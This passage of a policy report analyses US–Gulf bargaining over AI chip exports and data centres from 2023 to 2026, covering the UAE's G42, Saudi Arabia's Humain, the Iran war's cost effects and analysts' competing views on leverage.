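The UAE is changing its plans in response. Four of The Straits Times's sources said the 5-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials have considered air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and two people told the paper the first phase would continue with some extra protection. In September, G42's subsidiary Khazna still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the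 end of the year.

Foreign companies have reacted in different ways. Responsible Statecraft reports that Pure DC, a British data centre developer, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion, while the Canadian investor Brookfield kept a $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar. Microsoft still planned to open its Saudi cloud region in November. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states, expects "delay and diversification rather than abandonment".

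The war could also make the UAE more dependent on its suppliers' engineers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes foreign executives and engineers starting to reconsider staying. If many left, G42 would find it harder to run a data centre without American help.

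### What the war did to the UAE's cost advantage

The most detailed comparison of Gulf and American sites is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It models a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, estimating construction and running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus the business's value at the end.

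Speed matters most in this model. A 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay in the United States costs $543 million, about 5.5% of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. Chips cost much the same everywhere and account for most of the spending, so cheap land or labour makes little difference.

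Before the war, the UAE ranked first. Building there took about 22 months from project approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, and a site was worth 3.5% more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then added the effects of a short and a prolonged war.

| Case | Added delay in the UAE | Rise in construction and other non-computer costs | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | Value of a UAE site compared with a US one |
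|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The model's insurance costs may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. An owner who insured a whole site at that rate would pay five to ten times the model's figure. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of the site.

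The model also leaves out the war's effect on demand. A 5% rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5%. If a fall has the same effect in reverse, Gulf owners would lose almost all of their prewar advantage if they had to cut prices by 2% to reassure customers.

The 22-month figure is uncertain, since it draws partly on announced schedules. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, an earlier comparison by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. The record since then is mixed. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE's first two buildings in June 2025, so if the buildings open in December 2026, they will have taken about 18 months, despite the war. But a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is running more than a year late, according to Epoch AI.

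GovAI found that total costs were similar in the UAE and the United States, and that energy was cheaper in the United States. Its model did not include differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, which account for most of the UAE's advantage in the Carnegie model. In both models, therefore, the UAE has little to offer on cost alone. If it cannot build faster, its appeal to American companies comes from subsidies, Gulf investment or access to customers in the region.

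### Grid queues and local votes in the United States

Building in the United States is also getting harder. A new power plant took five years on average to connect to the American grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Buyers in North America now wait more than two years for large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users. The Gulf states offer spare land, money to build power plants and governments that can approve them quickly.

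American companies have partly avoided the queues by generating power on site. OpenAI opened the first phase of its Abilene data centre, with 147 megawatts of power, in thirteen months. That is faster than the UAE's average, but Texas has unusually favourable rules, and gas turbines and transformers are scarce there too.

Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) counts 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents there and elsewhere cited electricity and water bills and air pollution.

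A company that loses a vote in one town can try another, so these votes probably delay some projects by months without stopping construction nationally. But in the Carnegie model, a delay of months is enough to change the ranking. If the war is short, an extra delay of about three months in the United States would erase American sites' 1.7% lead. If the war is prolonged, erasing their lead would take a delay of about sixteen months.

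The Gulf would not necessarily gain from such delays. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth place in the pre-war ranking, behind the UAE but also behind Finland, India and Canada, where American companies could build without the risk of Iranian missiles.

On 20 November, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad (Rainey 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers*). He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. Before the war, the UAE's advantage was worth about $350 million on a 100-megawatt site, so a larger tax would have cancelled it.

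Such a tax might not apply to a site that G42 built, owned and rented to an American tenant. If so, the tax would encourage G42 to own the chips, while the April 2027 deadline in the export rules encourages American companies to own them. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about US policy could give the region's own technology companies an advantage.

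### Whose alternatives improved in 2026

The hosts' alternatives improved only slightly. Huawei will make nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's best chip to fall further behind Nvidia's next year. MGX has more money to invest abroad, but that does not give Abu Dhabi its own computing power. The July export rule made it easier for the UAE to buy American chips, so the UAE has more to lose from a break with Washington.

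The balance of alternatives moved towards the American companies in 2026. They did not find better places to build, but the war reduced the value of a Gulf site by more than the November votes are likely to have reduced the value of an American one, so the companies now give up less by going elsewhere. Amazon's customers have shown that they can leave, and no Gulf site on the scale of OpenAI's American ones is running yet.

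That shift could reverse without any change in the chips already in the Gulf. A lasting peace would lower insurance costs and shorten construction delays, while American opposition to data centres could keep growing. If the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi come online on time and later phases follow as quickly, the UAE will be able to offer American companies the large amounts of power they are struggling to get at home.

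## The record of bargaining, 2023 to 2026

If the chips already in a country give its government leverage, that government should get better terms as more chips arrive. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have bargained with Washington over chips several times since 2023, and their terms improved, especially the UAE's. But the UAE made its biggest gain in July 2026, when G42 had received only a first batch of the chips it wanted.

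### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

When Washington began requiring licences for AI chip exports to the Gulf in 2023, G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. It removed the equipment and moved some of its work to Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments.

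G42 also sold its Chinese shares, but this was a limited concession by Abu Dhabi. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the shares ended up in a new investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also controls. Some members of Congress remained suspicious. According to *G42 (company)*, an online encyclopedia entry, a congressional committee accused the Emirati ambassador of preventing it from meeting G42's representatives, and Microsoft later changed its investment to give itself more oversight.

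These concessions won G42 an American partner but no lasting right to buy chips. Nine months after Microsoft invested, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have strictly limited chip sales to the UAE and most other countries.

### The May 2025 framework

The Trump administration announced the end of that rule in May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf. During the visit, the UAE reached a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

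In return, the Gulf states mainly offered money. The UAE promised to match investment in its own data centres with investment in American ones, and has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion.

Lawfare argued that Washington was in a strong position and should ask for more, since only American companies could supply the best chips in large numbers. It suggested requiring Saudi Arabia and the UAE to limit their investments in Chinese AI companies and replace some Chinese cloud services. In 2024 Aramco's venture capital arm had joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI start-up. TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, ran on a cloud owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

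Washington does not seem to have obtained either concession. Just Security's analysis of the July 2026 deal found no visible change in the UAE's relations with China.

### Six months without licences

The framework did not replace the licence requirement, so G42 still had to wait. In July 2025 some American officials were holding up the agreement and proposing that G42 receive no chips directly, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *G42 (company)*.

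American companies got their chips first. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* reports that BIS licensed Nvidia in early October to supply American customers in the UAE. Microsoft announced a licence about two weeks before the Emirati company G42 received one, and Newsio (2025) noted that Microsoft's announcement did not mention G42. Washington could therefore keep the wider project going while it withheld chips from G42.

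On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain of up to 35,000 GB300s each, or their equivalent. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, which the department was still discussing with the companies.

Just Security reports that the department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The day before the approval, the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, raised his country's pledge to $1 trillion during a visit to Washington, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* notes that he also secured F-35 fighter jets and a civil nuclear agreement on that visit. It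 is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra $400 billion was for chips. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* adds that the US and Saudi Arabia discussed American supervision of the chips inside Saudi data centres.

In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed, as a further safeguard, to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was misusing its clusters. He said the UAE had worked to address concerns Washington raised about particular transactions with China (The National, 2026).

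### The upgrade of July 2026

By the start of summer, disputes inside the Trump administration had stalled exports again, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated. Sheikh Tahnoon had directly approached the White House after the Iran war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. In July BIS exempted the Emirati government and a list of approved companies from the licence requirement, though G42's exemption lasts only until April 2027.

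The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons in the Federal Register for easing export controls for the UAE. It said the UAE had supported the United States in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran. It also said the UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had investments worth more than $1 trillion in the United States. That figure may include pledges or purchases of ordinary shares, since it is not far below the UAE's total pledge of $1.4 trillion. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

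The UAE did not meet the usual standard for such favourable treatment. It is the only country in its new group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

Just Security argues that Washington gave up control over computing power and got little for it. It also says the rule makes it easier for Chinese companies to use American chips remotely and encourages construction within range of Iranian missiles. It found no new Emirati security commitments apart from the reported promise to make G42 mostly American-owned. Washington got somewhat more than Just Security suggests, because that promise could turn out to be a large concession and G42 had already agreed to the monitoring system in February.

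| Date | What the Gulf side gave | What it got | Chips already delivered under these deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese shares | $1.5 billion from Microsoft, but no exemption from licensing | None |
| May 2025 | Pledges to invest in the United States | A preliminary 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 | None |
| November 2025 | Security conditions and, from Saudi Arabia, a larger pledge | Licences for up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | None |
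| July 2026 | Support in the Iran war, renewed pledges and a reported promise on G42's ownership | No licences or limits for the UAE's approved entities | A first batch for G42 and some for Humain |
| Late 2026 | G42 discusses selling a majority stake to Americans | Nothing yet | Unknown |

### What the timing says about installed chips

If G42 had received all 35,000 chips by July 2026, they would have cost about $1.75 billion at $50,000 each, or about 0.125% of the UAE's investment pledge. G42 probably owned the chips too, so American companies would have lost little except future sales if a dispute had cut off their access to them.

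The differences between the three hosts also count against Vernon's explanation. The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had licences for the same number of chips, and Humain had received some by December 2025, but BIS upgraded only the UAE. Bahrain has hosted Amazon's data centres since 2019, longer than the UAE has, and still needs licences.

American companies had other equipment in the UAE, including Microsoft's chips and Amazon's damaged data centres. The companies would have suffered in a serious quarrel, which may have made Washington more willing to help. But there is no public sign that Abu Dhabi threatened them, and most of the planned American investment had not yet arrived.

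The July upgrade doesn't fit the rival prediction well either. G42 had put a lot of money into halls that needed American chips, which should have made it easier for Washington to demand more. Instead, Washington dropped the licence conditions on new shipments. This may be partly because it was carrying out an earlier promise. The Commerce Department described the exemption as consistent with the framework of May 2025, which the two governments had agreed before any of these chips arrived. As in Thomas and Worrall's model, a host's terms can improve over time in a way both sides expected, without any change in leverage.

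The July rule still went beyond the original figures because it set no limit on quantity. Something else must explain why the UAE got so much, and why then.

### War and Emirati money

The war best fits the timing of the upgrade, which came about four months after the war began. Exports had stalled before the war and again during it. Just Security describes the UAE as a close and vocal supporter of the American side. But Israel fought alongside the United States and BIS did not move it into the same group, so supporting the war was not enough on its own, though Israel may also have needed the change less.

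The war may also have helped the UAE by making Gulf data centres riskier and more expensive. According to Just Security, officials probably wanted to get the American and Emirati projects moving again. If so, Washington improved the UAE's terms because the projects were in trouble, much as Chile eased its copper taxes in 1955 to attract investment. The UAE would then have gained better terms without gaining more leverage over American companies.

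In the November 2025 bargaining, the Commerce Department pressed for Emirati money. By July 2026 the UAE's trade minister was saying the country was ahead of schedule on its pledge, according to TNW. MGX had helped lead a funding round for Anthropic in February and was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). In March Judan, a financial group that Sheikh Tahnoon heads, announced it was buying 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami firm that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Judan buys major stake in US AI investor* (2026).

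The UAE's leverage comes from money it has not yet invested. Washington could freeze or tax what is already in the United States, but it cannot force Abu Dhabi to put money into the next funding round. Washington can therefore withhold future chips, and Abu Dhabi can withhold future capital. A large pledge was not enough, however, since Saudi Arabia had pledged $1 trillion and did not get the same treatment as the UAE.

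### Lobbying and the Trump family's business

Nvidia stood to gain from the upgrade, as did the eight American companies whose approval has no expiry date. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Jensen Huang had been the public face of Nvidia's efforts to sell to governments and had his own relationships with Gulf leaders. But Nvidia wanted to sell just as much in 2025, when Washington held its chips back, so its lobbying may explain why the administration favoured exports in general but not why it changed the rules in July 2026.

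If Washington approves Humain's orders more slowly after Huang's departure in November 2026, his lobbying may have been important, though the delay could also come from the scandal, which has strengthened support in Congress for new chip controls. Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments, so their overall direction should not change.

The most contentious explanation is that the Trump family's financial ties to Emirati investors influenced the decision. Shortly before the president returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars. In May 2025 the venture announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a digital token meant to stay worth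 one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin typically holds money to back the tokens and keeps the interest. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee reported that Binance still held more than $2 billion in USD1 in July 2025. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, that would earn the issuer about $80 million a year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the July rule corrupt. She said the president had made $263 million in connection with the sale of the 49% stake, citing his financial disclosure. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that nothing in the rule shows these dealings influenced the decision, though an official rule would be unlikely to mention them even if they had. In February, Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade. He said the UAE could have obtained the technology anyway, since the United States wants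 to export AI chips.

The timing does not show whether the financial ties influenced the approvals. The stake predates every approval, but G42 waited six months for its first licence under the framework and got a third of what it wanted, and exports then stalled again. The ties did not guarantee quick results, but they could still have made the White House more receptive when Sheikh Tahnoon asked for help. They might also explain why the UAE did better than Saudi Arabia, but so might the UAE's more vocal support in the war, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered. TNW reports no finding of improper conduct against anyone involved.

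### Making G42 an American company

Five days after the rule took effect, G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September, G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

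Bloomberg then reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included a new company in the United States, according to TNW's summary of the report. G42 declined to comment and had made no final decision. By early December, four months before its approval expires, G42 does not seem to have announced a buyer.

Washington's requests of G42 have become more intrusive. Washington first asked the company to give up Chinese equipment, then to let American officials monitor its clusters, and now wants it to become an American company. G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but they did not secure it permanent access. G42 can now buy far more chips than before, but its experience still supports the prediction that a host must keep making concessions to get its next delivery.

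Even American cloud companies needed licences for the UAE until July 2026, and BIS could require them again. TNW therefore overstates the effect of American ownership when it argues that it would turn a temporary licence into a lasting property right.

A sale would also recreate the situation Vernon described, because Americans would own most of G42's data centres while Abu Dhabi still controlled the electricity, land and permits. The new shareholders would bear the chips' future depreciation, and Abu Dhabi would keep much of its leverage over the site. The buyers would presumably ask for protection against that leverage, or pay less.

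G42 is negotiating before its largest site, Stargate UAE, has an operating record. As of 26 October, the first 200 megawatts were not expected to start operating until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Once customers depend on the site, G42 may be able to hold out for better terms, but its approval could expire before then.

### Saudi Arabia's position

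Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one partner over the others. No formal talks with Riyadh are publicly known. BIS kept the Saudi licence requirement in its November 2026 rule on remote access, so Saudi Arabia still lacked equal status with the UAE in early December.

Humain has kept adding chips without the upgraded status that the UAE received in July 2026. AMD accelerators were serving its customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the November 2025 approvals as a precedent for later deals, and Riyadh can now cite the UAE's upgrade as well. Washington's terms for a Saudi upgrade would help distinguish between the explanations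 for the UAE's. If Saudi Arabia won the same status mainly by delivering on its investment pledge, wartime support would look less important. If Washington also demanded American ownership of Humain, the conditions on G42 would look like a general policy.

### Would Washington really withhold chips?

Washington has already withheld chips from the Gulf. G42 waited from May to November 2025 despite a framework that the president had promoted, and deliveries then stalled again. These delays seem to have come more from disagreements among officials than from a plan to extract concessions. That may have made them more effective, because a promise from the White House was not enough to end them. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule leaves no room for such disagreements over the UAE, but Humain still has to get each licence through the same bureaucracy.

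A lasting refusal is less credible. Washington approved sales after both delays, and the second delay ended with much looser rules. American officials have also said publicly that they want to sell, which weakens any threat to refuse sales the next time Washington asks for something. The Commerce Department promised in November 2025 to keep supporting exports to both countries, and in January 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks appeared in Davos with G42's chief executive. G42's press release, *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (PR Newswire, 2026), presented the partnership as essential to American competitiveness.

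Chip sales to China weaken the threat further, because the main official reason for restricting Gulf purchases was that the chips might help Chinese companies. In August 2025 Trump loosened the limits on sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, AGSI reports. In November 2026 the United States approved sales by Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by Arab News (*US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). The August 2025 decision covered less advanced chips than those the Gulf wants, so Washington could still refuse to supply the newest ones. But punishing G42 for serving a Chinese customer would be awkward if that customer can buy American chips itself.

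G42 has nevertheless behaved as if the threat were real. It gave up Huawei, accepted monitoring and is considering selling control of the company. It would have little reason to do these things if it were sure of getting chips anyway. The possible sale is weaker evidence than the other two concessions, because a company planning a 5-gigawatt campus might want American capital in any case.

No Gulf host has openly broken a deal, so it is unknown how Washington would respond. The response may depend on who is president. According to Just Security, the UAE's upgrade could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. The next president takes office in January 2029, when chips delivered in late 2026 will be a little over two years old and G42 will need newer ones to stay near the frontier.

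## What analysts conclude

Analysts disagree about who gains leverage from AI chips in the Gulf, partly because they are considering different chips and different years. In the Foreign Policy article *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warn that the United States could become dependent on the Gulf for AI, but also write that "for now" Washington can drive a hard bargain. The two claims are compatible because Washington controls the next delivery of chips, while the dependence would come from data centres that had not yet been built.

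### Why hosting might give the Gulf leverage

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare the danger of hosting AI chips in the Gulf to America's long dependence on Middle Eastern oil. They expected cheap energy and Gulf money to draw American AI companies abroad, even if Washington sold chips only to those companies. Each company would feel pressure to move if its competitors did, and Washington would then have to accommodate the rulers of the countries where the companies had built.

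This assumes that the companies could not easily leave. Yet the same article says they could find plenty of power in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. If so, the dependence would last about as long as it takes to build a replacement, an estimated two to three years in most of the countries in the Carnegie model. That delay would hurt a company racing to train the best model, but it is short compared with fifty years of dependence on oil.

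The paper behind that model comes closest to Vernon's theory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. They add that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI computing could gain power like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing would probably be enough to do real harm if the threat to take it offline were credible.

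The Gulf could conceivably reach such a share. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would have about 9% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia will make in 2026, though a smaller share of all the world's chips by 2028. Making the threat credible would be harder. An oil exporter that cuts production can sell the oil later, and in 1973 the price rose so much that exporters earned more from selling less. But unused computing time is lost for good, and the chips keep ageing. At the Carnegie model's prices, shutting down a gigawatt would cost nearly $2 billion a month in revenue, and G42 would probably lose its rent.

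The Gulf states have not formed a bloc. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an unsigned analysis from 2026, points out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building competing data centres instead of bargaining together as they sometimes have through OPEC.

Most of Amazon's customers restarted their work elsewhere after Iran's strikes, but this is only weak evidence against the OPEC comparison, because they mostly used ordinary cloud services. The case for leverage through hosting would be much weaker if a Gulf site with hundreds of megawatts of AI chips closed for months and its tenants replaced the capacity cheaply.

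Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy returned to the subject in a July 2026 Just Security article with Andrew Leber. They criticised the loss of American control over computing power and predicted that the UAE would gain influence over American AI policy. But the UAE does not automatically gain leverage when the US loses control. G42 can make a threat of its own only if Americans come to rely on its data centres.

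The article's phrase "near-unfettered access" is also slightly exaggerated, since BIS still has to approve recipients by name, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains. If Washington set strict new conditions for renewing G42's approval in April 2027 and G42 accepted them, it would be hard to argue that Washington had given up control.

Other critics of the 2025 deals worried more about chips already in place. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* notes that a host can cut the power at any time, and compares Washington to a bank that has lent so much that the borrower's default has become the bank's problem. The comparison works for chips that American companies own, but not for chips that G42 has bought, because the supplier has already been paid.

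The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the policy almost impossible to reverse, because adversaries can more easily acquire American technology once it is abroad. That is a security risk, but it would not give Abu Dhabi leverage over Washington.

### Why Washington might keep the upper hand

In 2025, Lawfare argued for a tougher bargain on the grounds that America has a near-monopoly on the best chips. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argue that this should still give Washington leverage after the first chips arrive. AI chips need replacing every three to five years, so the strongest tool is the threat to cut off future licences. They thought American leverage was probably greater in 2025 than it would be for years to come.

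They also suggested how many chips Washington could approve without giving up its lead. They considered tens of thousands over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres on the scale of the leading American ones, and over a million for one company by 2027 could be enough to build the world's largest training cluster. G42's first licence was well below 400,000, but the July 2026 rule set no limit. The thresholds are also outdated, since Colossus 2 alone exceeds the higher one.

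The argument depends on American companies keeping their lead and on Washington being willing to refuse sales. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, warns that foreign buyers may adopt substitutes over time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise thought the time for good deals might be running out as Chinese chips improved. Huawei still makes too few chips for this to matter much. The American position would look weaker if a Gulf company filled a large data centre with Chinese chips and kept its customers. In the next few years, a more likely sign of weakness would be a Gulf company openly breaking a condition and still receiving its chips.

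*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* identifies a second source of American influence in Washington's legal authority over American companies that operate data centres abroad. The CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data, may require American operators to hand over records wherever their servers are. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, these records include the questions users ask AI systems, which could reveal what crises a ministry was planning for. If G42 became an American company, Washington could probably claim this authority over its data centres too. Unlike export controls, this authority would not weaken as other countries' chips improved, though Washington would probably have to negotiate its use with the UAE.

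### The case for selling more

American officials defend the deals mainly as a way to win market share. David Sacks argues that the companies with the biggest ecosystems win, as Microsoft and Intel did in the 1990s (Combs, 2026, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*). In his view, the United States will have won the AI race with China if the world is using American chips and models in five years. In March 2026 he called the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

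Officials also play down the risk that the chips will reach China. Sacks says modern AI computers are too large to smuggle easily and are simple to inspect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the G42 deal had "strong security guarantees", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion when it upgraded the country in July 2026.

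This argument conflicts with Lawfare's, although both expect the United States to come out ahead. Washington has to be willing to refuse a sale to win concessions, but it has to keep selling to build the biggest ecosystem.

Sacks also assumes that countries buying American chips will use American AI models. ChinaTalk doubts this, because a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. There is already some evidence against the assumption. An Abu Dhabi university worked with G42 and Cerebras on K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, run in Aramco Digital's data centres, according to Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?*. If Gulf companies came to run mainly Chinese models on their American chips, the United States would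 have gained the chip sales Sacks hopes for but not the widespread use of American models.

### Mutual dependence

Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin describe an "asymmetric interdependence" in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, in which the United States needs the Gulf in order to expand AI quickly and the Gulf states need American technology to diversify their economies. They doubt that anyone could dominate computing as oil exporters once dominated energy, because computing has several chokepoints, including chips, software and energy. Disruption at any one of them could still do damage. They expect data centres to tie Washington to the region more closely than it admits in its official strategy.

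Their argument depends on American companies being unable to get enough power at home, and it would fail if those companies met their needs there or in allied countries. It also depends on China being a real alternative for the Gulf. In Foreign Policy's *Why the US Should Build Data Centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, Mohammed Soliman similarly warns that China would quickly fill the gap if Washington turned away. Huawei's low output makes that unlikely for now.

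The Iran war gives little support to the idea that data centres bind Washington to the Gulf. According to Just Security, some observers had thought Gulf states were investing in American AI partly to secure American military support. Instead, those states had to deal with the consequences of a war Washington had chosen to fight. But their data centres were still small, so the war is weak evidence of how Washington would behave once the larger sites were running.

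*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* adds that chipmakers depend on the Gulf. Qatar supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the gas that Taiwan burns to generate electricity. This could give leverage to Qatar and to any country able to close the Strait of Hormuz, but that leverage would not come from hosting chips.

Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations, calls American leverage "fragile" in *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025). American companies can audit their Gulf partners and revoke access to models or cloud services, but this leverage disappears if the data centre stops working or nobody enforces the rules. Congress might also force a complete cut-off if a Gulf government used AI for repression, which would end Washington's leverage.

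McKinley recommends contracts that automatically reduce a buyer's access to computing if a banned supplier or person gets into the system, and restore it once the buyer fixes the problem. These small, reversible penalties would help with violations too minor to justify stopping every delivery. In July 2026 Washington instead dropped the licence conditions on new shipments, which supports McKinley's view that the leverage is fragile. If Washington caught a Gulf company breaking the rules, reduced its access and got it to comply, the leverage would look stronger than he thinks.

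McKinley also expected a major outage to damage partners' trust and help China. So far the UAE has not reacted that way. It kept pressing Washington for American chips after Iran damaged Amazon's data centres.

### Views from the Gulf

Siddharth Yadav, a researcher at a Gulf-based think tank, accepts that the region will depend on foreign chips for the foreseeable future. In ORF Middle East's *Technology Sovereignty After Conflict*, he advises governments to secure reliable access through several suppliers and lasting political relationships. He says they should then concentrate on what they can control, such as where they store data and how they adapt and use AI models.

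Yadav's advice works only if Washington does not use its control over chips to decide how hosts use them. Washington has already done this to some extent by restricting Chinese customers and getting G42 to build a monitoring system. Gulf governments would have much less control than Yadav hopes if Washington also told them which models they could run.

He also points out that AI companies have leverage of their own. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the US military could use the company's models, and even the Pentagon could not settle the matter alone. A Gulf government that buys the same technology faces similar restrictions and has less influence over them. Al Majalla describes Chinese models as a partial answer, since Gulf developers can use them to bargain with American companies over prices and technology transfer.

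An Emirati writer says in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips* that the UAE wants to produce computing power and rent it to the whole region, and calls this the country's boldest bet and the one "most likely to fail". G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described the relationship with Washington in January 2026 as a partnership "built on trust". G42 had recently received its first licence and still needed more, so Xiao had good reason to sound confident in public.

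### Different chips, different years

| View | Who would have leverage over whom | Which chips | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues on hosting | Gulf states over American companies and Washington | Installed | Once the Gulf has a meaningful share of world computing |
| Lawfare, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy on licences | Washington over Gulf states | Future deliveries | While American companies lead, with replacements due every three to five years |
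| Sacks | American companies over Chinese competitors | All chips sold, and the models that run on them | About five years |
| CSIS | Each side over the other | Installed and future | As the Gulf's data centres grow |
| War on the Rocks | Washington over Gulf companies | Mainly installed, with the cloud services that run on them | As long as someone enforces the conditions |
| ORF Middle East | Gulf states over their own data and uses of AI | Installed | The near term |

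Few of these views contradict each other directly. Lawfare and CSIS disagree about whether China could replace American suppliers, and the production figures support Lawfare's position for now. Most of the other differences concern how large the Gulf's data centres will become and whether Washington will use the power it has.

### The obsolescing bargain by name

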